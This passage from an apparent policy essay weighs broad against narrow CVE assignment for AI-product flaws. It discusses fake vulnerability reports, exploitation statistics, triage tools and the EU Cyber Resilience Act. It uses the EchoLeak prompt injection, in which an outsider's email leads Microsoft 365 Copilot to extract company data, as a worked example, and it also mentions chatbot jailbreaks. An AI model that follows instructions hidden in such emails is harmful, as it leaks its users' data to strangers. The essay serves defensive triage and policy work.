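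A check requiring much less effort would also have worked. Nair (2026) opened a ticket for one of the fakes on Red Hat's bug tracker, *Bug 2507902*, and Petr Khartskhaev dismissed it there within five hours because the version named in the report did not contain the code in question. At the July forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool that automates such checks by looking for the files and functions a report mentions and summarising the results for a maintainer.

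The fakes are therefore a poor argument for the narrow policy. Supporters of the broad policy want IDs for real weaknesses, and the fakes involved none. Both policies require someone to establish that a flaw exists, and rule 4.2.2 already requires reasonable evidence of this. Requiring a realistic attacker instead excludes flaws that exist but that nobody could exploit.

A fake report about a hosted AI assistant would be much harder to expose. An outsider can't check a line number in code she doesn't have, and if the attack fails when she tries it, the reporter can say that the model's output varies or that the supplier has since changed the model. Repeated, recorded runs may be the only evidence. A CNA that follows the broad policy has good reason to ask for them too, at least to confirm that the flaw exists.

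The episode also bears on the claim that mistaken IDs are easy to correct. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, only three days after Khartskhaev's reply. But it did so after complaints from several sources, and Hipp says that removing a record took far more proof than getting one published. SQLite is famous enough that several companies investigated for free, whereas the maintainers of a small AI agent might have to argue alone.

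### Whether more records mean more risk

Both sides can find support in the CVE Program's July forum. Gamblin argued that the catalogue is growing partly because more organisations are reporting flaws, and that only a small fraction of records need urgent action. His colleague Ben Edwards looked for signs that AI was speeding up publication and found some recent growth. He warned that AI discoveries become CVE records only after people have reviewed and coordinated them.

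When the organisers polled the audience, participants said their workloads had risen sharply and would be hard to sustain. Automation had brought limited relief, especially for open-source maintainers. In free-text answers, participants mentioned burnout, backlogs and reports that look professional but are wrong. A minority had noticed no meaningful change.

The organisers treated the poll as a trial, and it over-represents people who handle reports for a living. 49% of respondents worked on receiving and validating reports, and 44% on assigning or publishing CVE IDs. The poll is good evidence that these people are under strain, but it doesn't show that organisations using the affected software are in more danger, or that a narrower policy would reduce the strain.

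In its June forecast, FIRST advised people who maintain code to prepare for roughly twice the work. It advised people who patch running systems to expect a steady load, provided they concentrate on flaws that attackers are using or will soon use. This supports filtering after identifiers are assigned to help users, but such filtering does nothing for maintainers.

Counts of exploited flaws are less reassuring than they appear. VulnCheck reports that attackers use about 1.4% of flaws and that this share is stable. Because the list of flaws has doubled, a stable share implies that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its exploited list in 2026, according to Clubic. However, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity said in an August interview with Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. The firm also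 found that about 200 CVEs were exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, The Next Web reports. Some of the 1,363 may be older flaws whose exploitation only recently came to light.

Other counts show moderate growth. CISA had confirmed 283 exploited flaws by early November 2026, against 245 in all of 2025. Google, which uses a different and possibly stricter method, counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Risk has therefore probably grown, but much more slowly than the catalogue. Evidence of an attack often emerges months later, so the 2026 figures may still rise.

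Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. It recorded one attempt to exploit flaws an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the National Vulnerability Database. Defenders therefore have less time to filter, and a record for an unfixed flaw may help attackers before it helps anyone else. Many flaws in language models may never have a complete fix, so the CNA has to consider this risk when it decides how much detail to publish.

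### Five filters and one prompt injection

EchoLeak was a prompt injection that let a stranger's email extract company data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. It is a convenient test of filtering after an identifier is assigned, because its boundary and attacker are clear. Security teams have five common ways to decide whether to act on a record like this.

Many teams start with the severity score. EchoLeak's CVSS score of 9.3 would put it near the top of any list. The score describes a reasonable worst case, so it is the same for a company whose Copilot can search every contract and for one that barely uses it. Organisations can adjust a CVSS score to their own circumstances, but they first have to know what the assistant can read. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that teams also need to consider exploitation, exposure and the effect on their business.

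Scores can also be wrong from the start. Galinkin told the July forum that language models tend to exaggerate severity when asked for a number. They may do better if they assess each part of CVSS separately against its definition.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a short series of questions. In CISA's version, an analyst asks whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, whether success would give them partial or total control, and how much the organisation's work and the public's wellbeing depend on the product. A decision tree maps the answers to one of four results: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. CISA publishes its answers to the first three questions for many CVE records, and each organisation answers the last one itself.

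CISA judged that attackers could automate the EchoLeak attack, but there were no known victims. Under CISA's decision tree, a flaw can get the most urgent result only if attackers are already using it, so EchoLeak could at most reach Attend. Whether it did would depend heavily on how much the organisation relied on Copilot. The tree is more useful than a score of 9.3 because two companies can reasonably get different results from it.

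The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model, trained on past attacks, of which features of a flaw, such as published exploit code, tend to precede exploitation. The data on attacks come largely from sensors that recognise the traffic of known attacks. These sensors would probably miss an EchoLeak attack, because it arrives as an ordinary-looking email and the rest of it happens on the supplier's servers. A low EPSS score for a prompt injection might therefore mean only that attacks are going undetected.

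A list of exploited flaws would also have missed EchoLeak. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue requires reliable evidence of active exploitation, and there was none for EchoLeak. It also requires a clear remedy and a CVE ID. If a CNA refuses a flaw an ID because an attack seems unrealistic, and the attack then happens, CISA can't list the flaw until somebody assigns one. This is probably the best practical argument for the broad policy of assigning IDs first and discarding unimportant records later.

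Finally, a supplier can state that a flaw does not affect its product. In a common format called the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), the supplier gives a reason, such as that the product doesn't contain the vulnerable component or that an attacker can't control the vulnerable code. Between April and July 2026, the CVE Program piloted a way for suppliers to add such information to other organisations' CVE records, according to a reposted newsletter, the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). Such statements can also limit the damage from bad records. For example, Red Hat states in *CVE-2026-51296*, its page for one of the invented SQLite flaws, that its products are not affected.

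Such a statement would do little for EchoLeak, because Microsoft fixed its own servers and customers had no vulnerable version left to check. It would be more useful for a flaw in a model that many suppliers use. A supplier whose application never passes strangers' text to the model could say that attackers can't control the input. The supplier makes this judgement about the threat model after the ID exists and for its own product. Customers still have to decide whether to believe it, as Ray's users found.

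### What the filters need to know about AI products

Each of these filters needs information that AI suppliers seldom publish. The most basic is which model a product contains. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to connect a flaw in one component to the products built on it, which leads to false alarms and manual work. She proposed putting precise references to source packages in a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. But a hosted model behind another company's assistant has no source package to list. FIRST's forecasters want equivalent lists for AI, partly because AI assistants now generate throwaway applications whose flaws never reach any registry.

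A user also has to know whose text her assistant reads, what data it can reach, and what it can do without approval. These facts determine whether a prompt injection threatens her at all, and they may differ between two employees who use the same version of the assistant.

CVSS also has no field for how often an attack succeeds, though it does record whether the attack depends on special conditions. Two assistants could have the same score even if one resists nearly every malicious email and the other resists almost none.

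NIST's new procedures make some of these gaps worse. NIST used to reanalyse every enriched record that was modified, but it now does so only if it knows of a change that materially affects its data. If a developer retrains a hosted model, a record may need a new end date or a lower estimate of risk. The CNA would have to add this itself and hope that users' tools pick up the change.

The narrow policy asks researchers to provide, before assignment, much of the information that the filters lack. A CNA that publishes without those details saves itself some work, but every user then has to find them or give up. Users of ordinary software can sometimes find them by reading the code, but users of a hosted assistant usually have to ask the supplier.

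### Three levels in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, makes a distinction of this kind. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that the Act distinguishes between a vulnerability, an exploitable vulnerability and an actively exploited vulnerability. An exploitable vulnerability is one that an attacker could use in practice. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that somebody has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

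Manufacturers must report a vulnerability only if it is being actively exploited. They do not have to report a previously unknown flaw, however dangerous it looks, if there is no evidence of malicious use. They will be able to report other vulnerabilities voluntarily, but the EU's reporting platform does not yet accept such reports.

The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, as planned, and the platform opened the same day, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must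 also inform affected users (Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*). The duty covers products already on the market, while most of the Act applies only from December 2027.

Suppose the Act covers the email assistant. When the researcher shows that a stranger's email can extract files from her test account, the supplier has an exploitable vulnerability but no duty to report it. If the supplier later finds evidence in its logs that somebody used the flaw to take a customer's files, its 24 hours to report begin once it is reasonably certain of this. The flaw could have had a CVE ID from the start. A broad policy on assigning IDs is therefore compatible with strict reporting duties, as long as those duties depend on evidence of exploitation and not on the ID.

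The approach has two weaknesses for AI. First, the evidence of a prompt injection will often be in the supplier's logs, so the company that has to report it is also the one that can most easily overlook it. Second, grading the duties doesn't settle what counts as a vulnerability. A developer may have thousands of logged conversations in which users jailbroke its chatbot without permission. If jailbreaks are vulnerabilities, nearly every chatbot has one under active exploitation, but if they aren't, the developer has no duty to report a vulnerability, however many of these conversations it has logged.
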